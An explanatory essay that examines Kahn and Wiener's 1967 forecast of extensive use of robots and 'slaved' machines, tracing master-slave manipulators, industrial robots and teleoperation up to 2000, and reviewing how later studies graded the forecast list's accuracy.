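# Kahn and Wiener's 1967 forecast of extensive use of robots and machines "slaved" to humans

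## What Kahn and Wiener predicted in 1967

*The Year 2000: A Framework for Speculation on the Next Thirty-Three Years* is a book by Herman Kahn and Anthony J. Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American policy research organisation. It came out in 1967. Table XVIII of the book lists one hundred technical innovations that the authors thought very likely in the last third of the twentieth century. Item 55 reads, in full:

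> Extensive use of robots and machines "slaved" to humans

Kahn and Wiener did not define the item, attach a number to it, or say how much use would count as extensive. Whether the forecast came true depends a good deal on how one interprets its nine words.

### The authors and the list

The book grew out of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' Commission on the Year 2000. Lawrence K. Frank, a social psychologist and retired foundation official, proposed the commission in January 1964 to write an "Agenda for the Year 2000". The Academy agreed, the Carnegie Corporation funded it, and the sociologist Daniel Bell chaired it. Bell described its origins in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), a special issue of the Academy's journal, Daedalus. The commission first met in full in October 1965 and decided that it needed "baselines", a set of likely and possible developments to use as a starting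 point for debating policy. Kahn, a member of the commission, took on the work of preparing them with his colleagues at Hudson.

Kahn was a physicist and military analyst at RAND, the research organisation that served the US Air Force, from 1948 to 1961, and made his name with books on nuclear war. He co-founded the Hudson Institute in 1961 and turned from strategy to the long-term future in the middle of the decade, according to Luke Muehlhauser's 2016 study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. Wiener, eight years younger, chaired Hudson's Research Management Council. Their book drew on five years of the institute's work, most of it about economies, populations and the balance of power, and the hundred innovations take up five pages.

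Kahn and Wiener had already published the list in Daedalus that summer, with Item 55 in the same words. They wrote there that each entry was important enough to make a significant change by itself, and that none was "merely an obvious minor improvement on what currently exists". They regarded the first twenty-five as fairly clear cases of progress and the next twenty-five as controversial. They included the last fifty, Item 55 among them, because these were "intrinsically interesting". They also wanted to show that anyone could fairly easily list a hundred near-certain and significant innovations, which does not suggest that they studied each entry at length.

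### What "slaved" meant to an engineer

Engineers of the 1960s used "slaved" in a narrower sense than the simple obedience most readers would take it to mean. The usage came from work with radioactive material. Marjan recalled in *Ground Support Equipment* that a fist-sized lead container and a pair of tweezers were generally enough in the early days. Nuclear weapons work then brought much stronger radiation, so laboratories moved the material into shielded rooms called hot cells, and workers needed a way to handle it from outside.

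Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, built an electric arm for this in the late 1940s, with a separate switch for each motion. It could carry things about, but operators worked slowly and by trial and error. Raymond Goertz (1961), in *Human Factors in Design of Remote-Handling Equipment*, describes how he and his Argonne colleagues solved this by controlling the arm in the cell with a similar arm outside it, so that the two always moved alike. They called the pair "master-slave" because one arm controlled the other, but Goertz added that really "the whole system becomes the slave of the human operator". Kahn and Wiener's phrase, six years later, is very close to his, though the term was common enough by then that they could have got it elsewhere.

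The operator of a master-slave manipulator grips a handle at the end of the master arm and moves it as if reaching for the object. Any object can shift in three directions and turn about three axes, so the arm needs six independent motions, and a seventh to close the tongs. In the mechanical version, linkages carry each motion through the wall to the slave arm. In the electric version, a servo does this. A sensor detects when a joint on one arm is out of line with the matching joint on the other, and an amplifier turns that signal into power for a motor at each end, which brings the joints back into line. The two motors push equally hard in opposite directions, so when the slave arm meets something solid, the operator feels the resistance through the handle.

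Goertz considered this force feedback very important. He described manipulation as a series of collisions, since a hand has to bump into an object before it can hold it, and an arm that does not yield will hit hard. He thought a stiff arm on a spacecraft or near a parked aircraft could easily punch through the craft's skin. Even with force feedback, the arms were clumsy. An Air Force laboratory had found that Argonne's Model 8 took six to ten times as long as a bare hand, and Goertz thought even this overstated the machine's ability, because the testers had chosen jobs it could do. He estimated that it was still about ten times as fast as switch-operated arms.

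General Electric's Handyman was more ambitious. *Operator-Machine Relationships in the Manipulator*, a paper by Mosher and Knowles from the same 1961 conference, describes a two-armed hydraulic machine with only electric wiring between master and slave. It worked in a cell 160 feet long, and the operator watched from up to 100 feet away, through windows, with binoculars or on television. The slave hand could pick up 75 pounds. The operator could choose to feel a third, a fifth, a tenth or none of the force on it. General Electric's operators preferred a third, which made a full load feel like 25 pounds. With no feedback, two arms holding one object could strain against each other unnoticed. Operators also lost track of which finger was which when the slave's forearm twisted far enough, and painting the fingers different colours did not help.

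Cost was the larger obstacle. *1958-9 – GE Handyman*, on the robot history website Cyberneticzoo, reports that General Electric used such machines in its own plants but dropped plans to develop them further because the electronics were bulky and the servos too expensive for anything except special projects. In the mid-1960s the company went on to Hardiman, a powered suit that was still unfinished when Kahn and Wiener wrote. The operator stood inside and wore the master as an inner frame, while a larger outer frame, the slave, copied each movement with far greater strength.

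The technology worked but was expensive, and people expected a lot of it. In 1967, the same year as the book, NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission published a survey of the field, *Teleoperators and human augmentation*. Its title uses the term that later replaced "master-slave". In teleoperation, a person controls a machine from a distance, seeing or feeling what it does and steering it as it works. Time's *Technology Extending Man's Grasp* called much the same thing "telefactoring" and reported the hopes of William Bradley, an electrical engineer. He thought it could let pilots and truck drivers work from a continent away, and eventually replace human beings on many space flights. A forecaster who had been listening to engineers like Bradley could reasonably have written Item 55 with remote control in mind.

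### The robots of 1967

The name "robot" also applied to the industrial robot, a reprogrammable arm that carries out set movements in a factory with nobody at the controls. George Devol invented one that he and the entrepreneur Joseph Engelberger sold as the Unimate, through a company named Unimation. George Munson, an early employee of the business, recalled in *story of robotics innovation* (2010) that Devol first called the machine Programmed Article Transfer and only later "Robot". The Unimate stored its instructions in a rotating drum memory and repeated them. The first one on an assembly line started work in 1961 at a General Motors plant in Trenton, New Jersey, where it unloaded a die-casting press, according to The Henry Ford's *Robot, First Unimate Robot Ever Installed on an Assembly Line, 1961*. The Unimate was soon welding too, and the Computer History Museum records that General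 Motors used it to attach parts to car bodies.

Early robot sales were small. Unimation spent years on market surveys and field tests and began full-scale production only in 1966, according to History of Information's *George Devol Invents Unimate, the First Industrial Robot*. The company took 19 years to turn a profit, according to AMT, the American manufacturing technology association. Some years after Trenton, General Motors ordered 66 Unimates for its plant at Lordstown, Ohio. Weber, an editor at the trade magazine *Assembly*, treats that order as the moment the business took off. The Unimate's main rival, the Versatran, had been around since 1963. Japan and Britain each got their first industrial robot, a Versatran, in 1967, the year Kahn and Wiener's book appeared.

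The word "robot" covered both these factory arms and the steered ones, so someone using it in 1967 could have meant either or both. Goertz spoke of a "slave robot" that Argonne had built with its new servos, and Mosher and Knowles called manipulators "robots" throughout.

### Three ways to read Item 55

Item 55 can therefore be read as predicting wide use of (A) robots of any kind, (B) teleoperated machines, or (C) general-purpose robot helpers that can do many different physical tasks in places not arranged for them.

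The grammar allows more than one of these readings. If "slaved to humans" describes only the machines, the forecast covers both robots and slaved machines, and a factory full of Unimates fulfills at least half of it. If the phrase also describes the robots, a Unimate does not obviously qualify, because nobody steers it, and reading B is the natural one.

The quotation marks around "slaved" don't show whether Kahn and Wiener were borrowing a technical term or using the word loosely. Elsewhere in the list, they put quotation marks around technical terms, such as "container ships" and "pagers", but also around words they meant loosely, as in home computers that would "run" the household, or "nonharmful" ways of "overindulging".

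Other entries in Table XVIII bear on reading A. Item 28 forecasts "general use of automation and cybernation in management and production", cybernation being the period's word for automation under computer control. If that covers robots on assembly lines, Item 55 ought to be about something else. But overlap elsewhere in the list weakens this argument. Kahn and Wiener gave human hibernation two entries, one for hours or days and one for months or years, and included tunnels and underground building in three, so Items 28 and 55 could overlap too.

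Reading C has the least support. Housework has its own entry, Item 25, "automated or more mechanized housekeeping and home maintenance", which a better dishwasher might satisfy. Kahn and Wiener also put "true" artificial intelligence in Table XIX, their list of 25 less likely possibilities. They would hardly have called a robot with its own judgement very likely if they thought the intelligence it needed was substantially less likely. Item 55 therefore seems to have required neither household robots nor machines that could think for themselves. Kahn and Wiener never discussed the question, so this is an inference from where they placed the items.

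In the same issue of Daedalus, Bell complained about breezy talk of gadgets and quoted a speech by Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, to the Women's National Democratic Club. Seaborg said that by 2000 housewives would probably have a robot "maid" shaped like a box, with one large eye on top, several arms and hands, and long pads on each side for moving about. Item 55 is a more modest claim than Seaborg's, or at least a much vaguer one.

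"Extensive" is no easier to define. A few entries in the list give figures, such as a television set for under $20 and copies for less than a cent a page, but none of the entries that use the word "extensive" do. Kahn and Wiener also used the word for specialist trades. Item 6 is "extensive commercial application of shaped charges", which are explosives formed to focus their blast. By that usage, a technology could count as extensive if it became routine in the industries that needed it, without being in every home, so readings A and B are easier to satisfy than they look.

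### How sure the authors were

Kahn and Wiener introduced Table XVIII by writing that for each entry one could find "a responsible opinion" that it was very likely to succeed before 2000, and usually long before. They added that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates".

Muehlhauser points out that this can be read in two ways. Kahn and Wiener may have expected 90 to 95 of the hundred forecasts to come true. Or they may only have agreed that 90 to 95 of them had a great likelihood of coming true, which he suggests might mean a 65 to 90 per cent chance each. On the second reading, between 59 and 86 of those forecasts would come true, even if every estimate were sound.

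Muehlhauser prefers the first view, and his reason lies in the next table. Kahn and Wiener thought success with the entries in Table XIX "substantially less likely" than with the hundred, and they gave rough odds for it: "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". Even money means odds of one to one. A factor of five either way gives odds from one to five up to five to one, and to turn odds into a probability one divides the chances in favour by the total:

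- at one to five, 1 ÷ (1 + 5) = 16.7 per cent
- at five to one, 5 ÷ (5 + 1) = 83.3 per cent

If everything in Table XIX is less likely than everything in Table XVIII, each of the hundred items in Table XVIII must have a probability above about 83 per cent. The argument is good but not conclusive, because "substantially less likely" might compare the two lists as wholes. In that case, a strong entry in Table XIX could be at least as likely as a weak one in Table XVIII. This reasoning also gives no separate figure for Item 55. Kahn and Wiener disagreed with five to ten of the hundred estimates and did not say which.

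One objection is that Kahn and Wiener were not predicting at all. They wrote in the introduction that the book was a framework for speculation, not an attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future. Bell, in his own introduction, said it was no "exercise in prophecy". Much of the book fits that description. It works through "surprise-free" projections, which carry present trends forward without upheavals, and Kahn and Wiener warned that such a projection might have less than one chance in a hundred of coming true and still be likelier than any rival.

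Muehlhauser answers that the disclaimer applies to those broad scenarios, not to the technology lists. In the lists, Kahn and Wiener described what was "probable" and gave betting odds. They also sorted the entries by likelihood. The least likely were the ten "radical possibilities" in Table XX, none of which they believed would occur by 2000, "or perhaps ever". Muehlhauser concedes that he may be misreading their intent and that the lists were secondary to the scenarios. Still, Kahn and Wiener were forecasting when they gave odds on outcomes by a given date, even if the preface calls the exercise something else.

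The earlier printing in Daedalus mostly supports him. Kahn and Wiener wrote there that innovation in the hundred areas "will almost certainly occur", which is stronger than the book's "probable". But innovation in an area is a weaker claim than the result the entry names, and some progress with slaved machines, short of extensive use, might have fulfilled it. The book comes much closer to predicting the named result, because it refers to "the innovation" itself being achieved before the year 2000.

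## What robots and remote-controlled machines were doing by 2000

By 2000, Kahn and Wiener's deadline, about 750,000 industrial robots were at work worldwide. There were probably thousands of teleoperated machines. A few thousand households owned a working robot, often a lawn mower.

### Industrial robots (reading A)

Robot sales grew slowly at first. Unimation had almost no competitors in the 1960s but had sold only 200 robots by 1970, according to *Computerized Manufacturing Automation* (1984), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. According to *Robot History*, a timeline by the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, the first Unimate cost $65,000 to make and Unimation sold it for $18,000.

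A spot welder clamps two sheets of metal together and fuses them at a point with an electric current, and a car body needs many such welds. According to Weber, General Motors built the first automated spot-welding line at Lordstown in 1970, with 28 robots. According to the International Federation of Robotics, Unimation's robots automated more than 90 per cent of body welding, compared with 20 to 40 per cent at traditional plants. Daimler-Benz had a robot welding line by 1971, and Fiat and Nissan had them by 1972. By late 1980, spot welders made up 1,400 of the 3,200 robots Unimation had installed.

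Car makers already had plenty of automatic machinery, but *Computerized Manufacturing Automation* explains that demand kept shifting and special-purpose machines became obsolete too soon. Robots were useful because car makers could reprogram them. Aircraft makers had less use for robots because they built very precise products in small batches, and early robots were not accurate enough and cost too much to adapt to each job.

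In the United States, annual shipments doubled from 3,060 robots in 1983 to 6,209 in 1985, according to trade association figures in the Chicago Fed's *Robots* (1987). Much of the demand came from General Motors, which placed 70 per cent of the orders at GMF Robotics, its joint venture with the Japanese firm Fanuc and by then the country's leading robot company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM Venture Now No. 1 in Robotics*. When car makers later cut their spending, GMF lost $90 million in orders and its sales fell to $103 million in 1987, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. Unimation shrank from about 1,000 employees when Westinghouse bought it in 1982 to five a few years later, according to the Association for Advancing Automation's *The Robotmakers*.

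The Chicago Fed partly blamed the slump on engineers who had tried to mimic human work routines, which made their robots expensive and in need of frequent maintenance. Japanese and European firms often sold simpler ones. Many people in American robotics instead blamed their customers for being too cautious. The slump hurt American robot makers more than it hurt robot use, because buyers turned to imports. Imports rose from $88.4 million to $181.4 million between 1984 and 1989, while American-made shipments fell by a third, according to the *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry*, a study by the Commerce Department's export bureau (BXA).

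The best worldwide figures come from World Robotics, an annual survey by the UN Economic Commission for Europe and the International Federation of Robotics. Robot sales passed 80,000 in 1990, fell to about 53,000 in 1993 and reached a record of almost 99,000 in 2000, according to a summary of the survey, *2001 was a record year for robot investment in Europe* (2003). The number in use grew more slowly, because factories were also scrapping old machines. About 720,000 were in use at the end of 1998, according to *UN World Robot Statistics 1999* (2000), and 743,000 a year later, according to *World survey reports boom in robot investment* (2001).

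These totals are estimates. The International Federation of Robotics' *World Robotics Industrial Robots* (2020) explains that Japan supplies its own figure, while for other countries the statisticians add up twelve years of sales and assume that every robot works for exactly that long. A pilot study in 2000 suggested that fifteen years was more accurate, which would raise the total for the end of 2001 from 757,000 to 1,020,000.

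The table shows where the robots were at the end of 2001, a year after the forecast period ended. The figures come from *2001 was a record year for robot investment in Europe* and *2001: EU robot sales reach record levels* (2003), two summaries of the same survey.

| Country | Robots in use | Robots per 10,000 workers, all manufacturing | Robots per 10,000 workers, car making |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 361,000 | about 270 | 1,600 |
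| Germany | just under 100,000 | 127 | 890 |
| United States | just under 100,000 (all North America) | between 34 and 52 | 700 |
| Italy | 44,000 | 102 | 980 |
| France | 23,000 | 63 | 540 |
| Spain | 16,000 | 62 | 670 |
| United Kingdom | 13,000 | between 34 and 52 | 520 |

Japan's lead is partly due to its broader definition of a robot. In the early 1980s its statisticians counted fixed-sequence machines, which repeat one set routine, and manual manipulators, which a person steers. The U.S. International Trade Commission excluded both from the industry study it began in 1983. By the broadest definition, Japan had about 77,000 robots at the end of 1980, according to a report from the American standards agency now called NIST, and fixed-sequence machines dominated that year's production. Up to 2000, the Japanese figures still included every type of robot device, notably the insertion machines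 used in electronics assembly. Japan narrowed its definition for new sales in 2001, but the older machines stayed in the total.

The total depends a good deal on how robots are defined, and Japan and South Korea both used broad definitions. Even the strictest count, which excludes both countries, gives 354,000 robots at the end of 2001.

The robots' work varied by country. In Japan, assembly was the largest use in 1993, accounting for 40 per cent of robots, according to UN figures in Fountain Magazine's *Industrial Robots*. In the United States, the largest use by 2000 was material handling (moving parts and loading machines), according to Weber.

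Whether this use was "extensive" depends on which workforce it is compared with. The usual measure is robot density, the number of robots for every 10,000 workers. Germany's density in 2001 was 127, or one robot for every 79 people in manufacturing. In German car making it was 890, or one for every 11. Japanese car plants had one robot for every six production workers in 1999. Portugal's density was eight, or one robot for every 1,250 people in manufacturing.

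The Japan Robot Association's *Summary Report on Technology Strategy* estimated that in 1997 robots generated 9.1 per cent of the value that Japan's car industry added to its materials, 8.7 per cent in electrical appliances, and 1.6 per cent across the rest of manufacturing. Robots were routine in car plants by 2000 and uncommon in most other workplaces. This easily counts as extensive use by the standard of Kahn and Wiener's shaped charges, but not if extensive use means robots in most factories.

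### Teleoperated machines (reading B)

After 1967, engineers used remote-controlled machines in places where sending a person was dangerous or impossible. Soviet controllers drove the Lunokhod 1 rover across the Moon in 1970 and 1971, watching through its cameras. The British Army began using a tracked robot called Wheelbarrow against bombs in Northern Ireland in 1972. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, engineers sent remotely driven vehicles into the reactor building's contaminated basement. From 1981, astronauts inside the Space Shuttle used hand controls to operate a Canadian-built arm in the cargo bay.

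The two Viking landers had robot arms on Mars in 1976, but a radio signal takes minutes to get there, so nobody on Earth could steer an arm as it moved. Controllers sent commands ahead of time and waited for the results. The way the arms were controlled was therefore more like a Unimate than like Goertz's manipulators.

Surgery was the newest use. The da Vinci, which the International Federation of Robotics dates to 1999, has four arms that carry instruments and cameras, and a surgeon controls them from a console. It works much like a master-slave manipulator, at a far smaller scale. Here the surgeon could have reached the patient by hand, but the machine had the advantage of operating through small incisions.

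World Robotics gives rough numbers for some of these machines, which it classes as service robots, meaning robots that do useful work outside manufacturing. About 12,000 were in professional use at the end of 2001, according to *2001 was a record year for robot investment in Europe*. Of these, 3,300 were underwater robots, 20 per cent (about 2,400) were demolition robots, and 15 per cent (about 1,800) were medical robots. The three groups total about 7,500, roughly one for every hundred industrial robots.

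That figure is only a loose guide to teleoperation. Some medical robots followed a stored path, with nobody steering. The figure could also be too low, because *UN World Robot Statistics 1999* defined a service robot as one that works "semi or fully autonomously". Read strictly, that excludes machines that a person controls at every moment, such as the older master-slave arms in nuclear laboratories. The true number of teleoperated machines could have been several times higher and still been tiny compared with the number of factory robots.

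Price was one reason, since an underwater or medical robot cost some hundreds of thousands of dollars. The more basic reason is that a teleoperated machine doesn't replace its operator. An employer who buys one pays for both the machine and a person to run it, and the two together may well work more slowly than the person would alone, as the Air Force found with Argonne's Model 8. This arrangement makes sense at the bottom of the sea or next to a bomb, but almost nowhere else. Bradley had hoped in the 1960s that truck drivers might work from a continent away, but in 2000 they still drove from inside their trucks.

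Reading B is therefore the hardest of the three to judge. Remote control had become a normal tool for bomb squads and in deep-water work, but it had not spread into ordinary work. That might be enough if "extensive" means routine in the trades that need it.

### Household and general-purpose robots (reading C)

Reading C is much easier to judge. Nobody in 2000 could buy a robot that would tidy a room or cook a meal. *World survey reports boom in robot investment* counts 6,600 service robots installed by the end of 1999. Almost half were domestic machines, including lawn mowers. Robot vacuum cleaners were only just reaching the market. Robots to help disabled people had "not yet taken off", and research institutes were still building prototypes.

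Toys were the only successful household robots. *UN World Robot Statistics 1999* suggests that sales of cheap entertainment robots might have reached several hundred thousand, but leaves them out of its totals. The same summary describes what a domestic robot might do in another ten to fifteen years, including emptying the dishwasher and putting the china in the cupboards. Seaborg had made a similar prediction more than thirty years earlier.

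HelpMate, a hospital robot from a company that Engelberger founded after Unimation, was the nearest thing to a general helper. It only carried items between departments, but it planned its own route through buildings full of people, which no Unimate could do. A hospital in Danbury, Connecticut, bought the first in 1988, and more than a hundred hospitals eventually used it, according to the International Federation of Robotics.

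Other mobile robots were less independent. Hans Moravec, a Carnegie Mellon University roboticist who had spent decades working on robot vision and movement, estimated in *Rise of the Robots* (1999) that only 10,000 commercial mobile robots were at work worldwide and that the companies behind them were "struggling or defunct". Most of the machines he counted were carts that followed wires buried in a factory floor.

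### Why factory arms succeeded

A Unimate could not see. Its operator moved the arm through a job once, and a drum recorded the joint angles at up to 200 positions, along with signals that kept the arm in step with conveyors and other machines, according to Weber. Replaying the recording worked only if each part was exactly where it had been when the operator taught the robot. Engineers in car plants built clamps and feeders to put each part there, so the robot didn't need to perceive it.

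Some factory robots did get cameras. At a General Motors foundry in Ontario in 1981, a vision system and three robots sorted as many as 1,400 castings an hour, but the system had to distinguish at most six kinds, all on the same conveyor belt.

A home is harder for a robot because people leave things in different places every day. The robot would have to recognise a cup it had never seen, work out how to grip it and detect if it slipped. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford tried a far simpler task, using computers connected to cameras and robot arms to find and pick up a few blocks on a table. Moravec (1993) recalled in *The Age of Robots* that the best programs took hours and often failed completely, and he thought a six-month-old child did much better.

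Errors are also harder to fix at home. A factory has technicians who can restart a stopped robot, and can fence off the area where an arm might hit someone. Moravec found that even industrial customers routinely returned mobile robots that had worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner, rolled over an employee's foot or fell down the stairs. He estimated that a robot had to run for six months without trouble before buyers would forgive a fault. The best experimental robots that mapped their own routes could run for days in an office corridor before getting lost.

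Adjusted for quality, the price of an industrial robot fell by about three quarters between 1990 and 2001. By the end of the 1990s, a factory commonly recovered the cost of a robot in one or two years and could expect it to last at least twelve. A household, by contrast, would use its robot for a few hours a day at most, and might earn nothing from the time saved. Moravec thought a consumer robot would have to cost about $1,000, at a time when he expected industrial ones to cost $10,000.

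Installation added to the cost. Burying guide wires under a concrete floor cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the more advanced robots that did without wires needed an expert to program each stretch of the route. Many factories that wanted robots to clean floors or patrol at night lost interest when they learned this. Relying on an expert would have been impractical in homes too, where moving the furniture could mean reprogramming the robot.

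### Moravec's argument from computing power

Moravec believed that all these failures happened because robots' computers were far too weak. He argued that mechanical arms good enough for manual work already existed, but computers capable of controlling them did not. People had underestimated the problem because seeing and moving feel easy, thanks to the large and efficient brain circuits that animals have evolved for them over hundreds of millions of years. Arithmetic feels hard because humans took it up recently and do it badly, so a computer can be better than a person at sums and still be very bad at finding a cup.

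He tried to measure the gap by starting from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, whose workings scientists understood fairly well. It detects edges and movement in about a million small regions of the image, around ten times a second in each. From his own work on robot vision, Moravec knew that a computer needs at least 100 instructions for one such detection. He measured computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, and scaled up from the retina to the brain by weight:

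- retina: 1,000,000 regions × 10 detections × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS
- weight of the brain relative to the retina's processing tissue: 1,500 grams ÷ 0.02 grams = 75,000
- whole brain: 75,000 × 1,000 MIPS = 75 million MIPS, which he rounded up to 100 million

Through the 1970s and 1980s, researchers controlled their robots with computers of about 1 MIPS. Computing became much cheaper in those years, but the computers used in robots became smaller and more affordable rather than much more powerful. Commercial mobile robots of the late 1990s had about 10 MIPS, which Moravec compared to an insect, just enough to follow a few chosen landmarks. He expected that 1,000 MIPS, roughly the brain of a guppy, would guide a robot reliably through unfamiliar places. The best desktop computers had only just reached that level.

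In 1993 he had used this reasoning to forecast that "universal robots", roughly the size and shape of a person, would appear between 2000 and 2010 with 1,000 MIPS of computing power. They would climb stairs, handle most everyday objects and run programs for different jobs, first in factories, warehouses and offices and eventually in some homes. Like personal computers, they would act for their owners "as literal-minded slaves". This matches reading C almost exactly, and one of the field's best-known researchers expected it at or after Kahn and Wiener's deadline. By 1999 he had moved to the late end of his range, writing that the first broadly competent universal robots would perhaps come by 2010, with 5,000 MIPS.

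Moravec's argument explains well why robots of the 1970s could barely stack blocks. It is weaker as a forecast, because he treats computing power as the main thing robots lacked. He scales up from the retina to the whole brain by weight, which assumes that the rest of the brain does the same sort of work at the same rate per gram, and his own estimate for the whole brain had risen tenfold since 1993. A more serious problem is that he based his figure for the retina on a task that programmers already knew how to do efficiently. Even a faster computer would have needed a program that could pick up any object in a kitchen, and nobody had one in 2000.

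One of Moravec's own examples is also evidence against a simple link between computing power and ability. In 1995 Navlab V, an experimental vehicle from his institute, crossed the United States, steering itself more than 95 per cent of the time with a laptop that ran at only 25 MIPS. A highway is orderly, a little like a factory, with painted lanes and traffic that mostly flows one way. That order seems to have mattered at least as much as the computer's speed.

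Moravec accepted that he could be wrong. In that case, he wrote, robots would still fail at some human or animal skill even after computers had matched the power of a whole brain, but he saw no evidence of such a skill so far. Nobody could test this in 2000 because, by his estimate, a typical personal computer was still about a million times too weak. His claim that a few thousand MIPS would be enough for a useful household robot was much easier to test, and computers were on course to reach that level within a few years.

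## How later graders judged the list and this item

Graders have generally found that fewer than half of the hundred forecasts in Table XVIII came true by 2000. But the totals depend on the marking rules, and a forecast as vague as Item 55 can pass under some rules and fail under others.

### What Albright's panel decided

Later gradings mostly start from one by Richard Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*. He asked eight experts, from a range of scientific fields in industry and universities, to judge all hundred forecasts independently. They used a five-point scale:

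- 1, "Bingo": a remarkable prediction that came true
- 2, "Okay": a good prediction that came true
- 3, "Not Yet": something that had not happened but still might
- 4, "Oops": just wrong
- 5, "What?", as in "What were they thinking?"

Albright averaged the eight marks and counted a forecast as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45 per cent of the forecasts passed, according to Muehlhauser. The four with the best marks were cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers, direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and multiple uses for lasers. The four with the worst were nuclear explosives for jobs such as mining, cheap ground-based missile defence, and the two entries on human hibernation.

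Item 55 is in neither group. It could have taken any of the other 92 places, so its absence does not show whether the panel thought it had come true. Neither Albright's abstract nor Muehlhauser's summary gives the item's score.

*What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* sorts the forecasts into nine fields: infrastructure and transportation, health and humans, materials, defence, computers and communication, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, and lifestyle. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, against 50 per cent or less in each of the other eight fields. There is no field for robots or manufacturing, so item 55 might belong with computers, infrastructure or even lifestyle, and the two sources don't show where Albright put it.

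Albright attributes the gap to the fact that computing and communications technology was already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so a forecaster could extend the trend. Falling costs also let more people learn the technology and contribute to it, which kept the trend going. Robots had no comparable record, since Unimation had begun full-scale production only the year before Kahn and Wiener's book came out.

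### How the averaging treats a vague forecast

Albright's scale combines whether a predicted event happened with how impressive the prediction was, which has odd effects near the pass mark. The votes in this table are invented to show how the rule works.

| Marks from the eight judges | Judges who think it happened | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight "Okay" | 8 | 2.0 | Accurate |
| Seven "Okay", one "Not Yet" | 7 | 2.125 | Not accurate |
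| Four "Bingo", four "Not Yet" | 4 | 2.0 | Accurate |
| Five "Okay", three "Not Yet" | 5 | 2.375 | Not accurate |

A forecast fails if even one judge marks it "Not Yet," unless another judge considers it remarkable. It can still pass when the panel is evenly split if its supporters rate it highly enough.

This is a hard test for an ambiguous item. A judge who took Item 55 to be about factory robots would probably have given it a 2, while one who pictured a robot servant would have given it a 3 or worse, even if they agreed completely about what robots were doing in 2000. Muehlhauser notes that the judges agreed most about forecasts with a plain meaning, such as direct satellite broadcasts, and least about ambiguous ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

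Muehlhauser also points out that, technically, one shouldn't average marks like these, because they are ranks, and the step from "Bingo" to "Okay" may not be the same size as the step from "Okay" to "Not Yet". He guesses that this made little difference to the overall result, though he didn't have the individual marks to check. That seems reasonable for a total across a hundred forecasts, but averaging could matter more for a single forecast close to the cutoff.

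### Were Kahn and Wiener overconfident?

Muehlhauser did not regrade the forecasts because he thought Albright's method was reasonable enough that doing so would add little. His page therefore has no separate score for Item 55. He did compare the results with how sure Kahn and Wiener had been. He argues that if they expected 90 to 95 per cent of the forecasts to come true and only 45 per cent did, they were hugely overconfident.

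One way to measure this is the mean squared error. For each forecast, take the stated probability, subtract it from 1 if the event happened or from 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The average over all the forecasts is the score, and lower is better. With 92.5 per cent as the stated probability throughout:

- each of the 45 forecasts that came true: (1 − 0.925)² = 0.0056
- each of the 55 that did not: (0 − 0.925)² = 0.856
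- average: 0.45 × 0.0056 + 0.55 × 0.856 = 0.47

Someone who knew nothing and gave every forecast a 50 per cent chance would have scored 0.25, which is much better. Even if Kahn and Wiener meant to give each forecast only a 65 per cent chance, the lowest figure Muehlhauser considers, their score would be 0.29, which is still worse.

Muehlhauser's main caveat is that nobody in 1967 asked a group of experts how likely each of the hundred innovations was, so it is hard to know which forecasts were bold and which were obvious. If other well-informed people would have got only 30 right, 45 was a good result. The lack of a baseline matters for judging how much Kahn and Wiener knew about technology, but much less for the charge of overconfidence, which compares their results only with their own stated odds.

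The vague wording is a bigger problem for that charge, because the number of hits depends on how strictly one marks. Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, went through the hundred forecasts after rereading Albright's paper. The low score had surprised him, since he and his colleagues had found their own forecasts to be about 67 per cent accurate. He marked more strictly than he usually does and judged that 49 per cent had clearly occurred by the turn of the century. He gave no credit for another 25 per cent that were close. Hines already knew Albright's result, so his check wasn't fully independent.

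Counting near misses as correct makes Kahn and Wiener look surprisingly less overconfident. If Hines had counted his near misses as correct, the total would have been 74 per cent and the mean squared error 0.23, slightly better than always saying 50 per cent. Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener did substantially worse than untrained people answering general-knowledge questions, who tend to be right 70 to 80 per cent of the time when they say they are 90 per cent sure. At 74 per cent, they would have been about as overconfident as those people. But if the forecast was that something would be achieved by 2000, a near miss is still a miss, and both gradings fall well short of 90 per cent. Kahn and Wiener were clearly overconfident, but it is harder to say by how much.

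None of this can be tested on Item 55 alone. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results over many forecasts, and a forecaster who is rightly 92.5 per cent sure will still be wrong about one time in thirteen. If Item 55 failed, it could have been one of those misses, and its success would not show that the confidence was justified.

### Forecasts that came true too early

In a later Open Philanthropy post, *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Muehlhauser reported finding only a few systematic gradings of long-range forecasts, including Albright's. He thought they all had many of the same limitations. Open Philanthropy also paid for a larger study by Bryce Space and Technology, an American firm that had graded technology forecasts for the Defense Department. Its analysts took 769 forecasts from 16 documents, including *The Year 2000*, and established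 what had happened for 435 of them (Mullins 2018, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*).

Of the 32 forecasts by Kahn and Wiener, 12 succeeded, or 37.5 per cent, close to the 35 per cent rate for all 435 forecasts. This result does not assess Table XVIII again, because more than half of the 32 are about population, health, work or income rather than inventions. These include forecasts of the share of the world's people living in Asia and the number of hours Americans would work.

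The study also used an unusual definition of success, which required an event to happen within 30 per cent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. For a forecast made in 1967 about 2000, the margin was about ten years (33 × 0.3), so the event had to happen between 1990 and 2010. An event that came too early counted as a failure, as did one that came too late.

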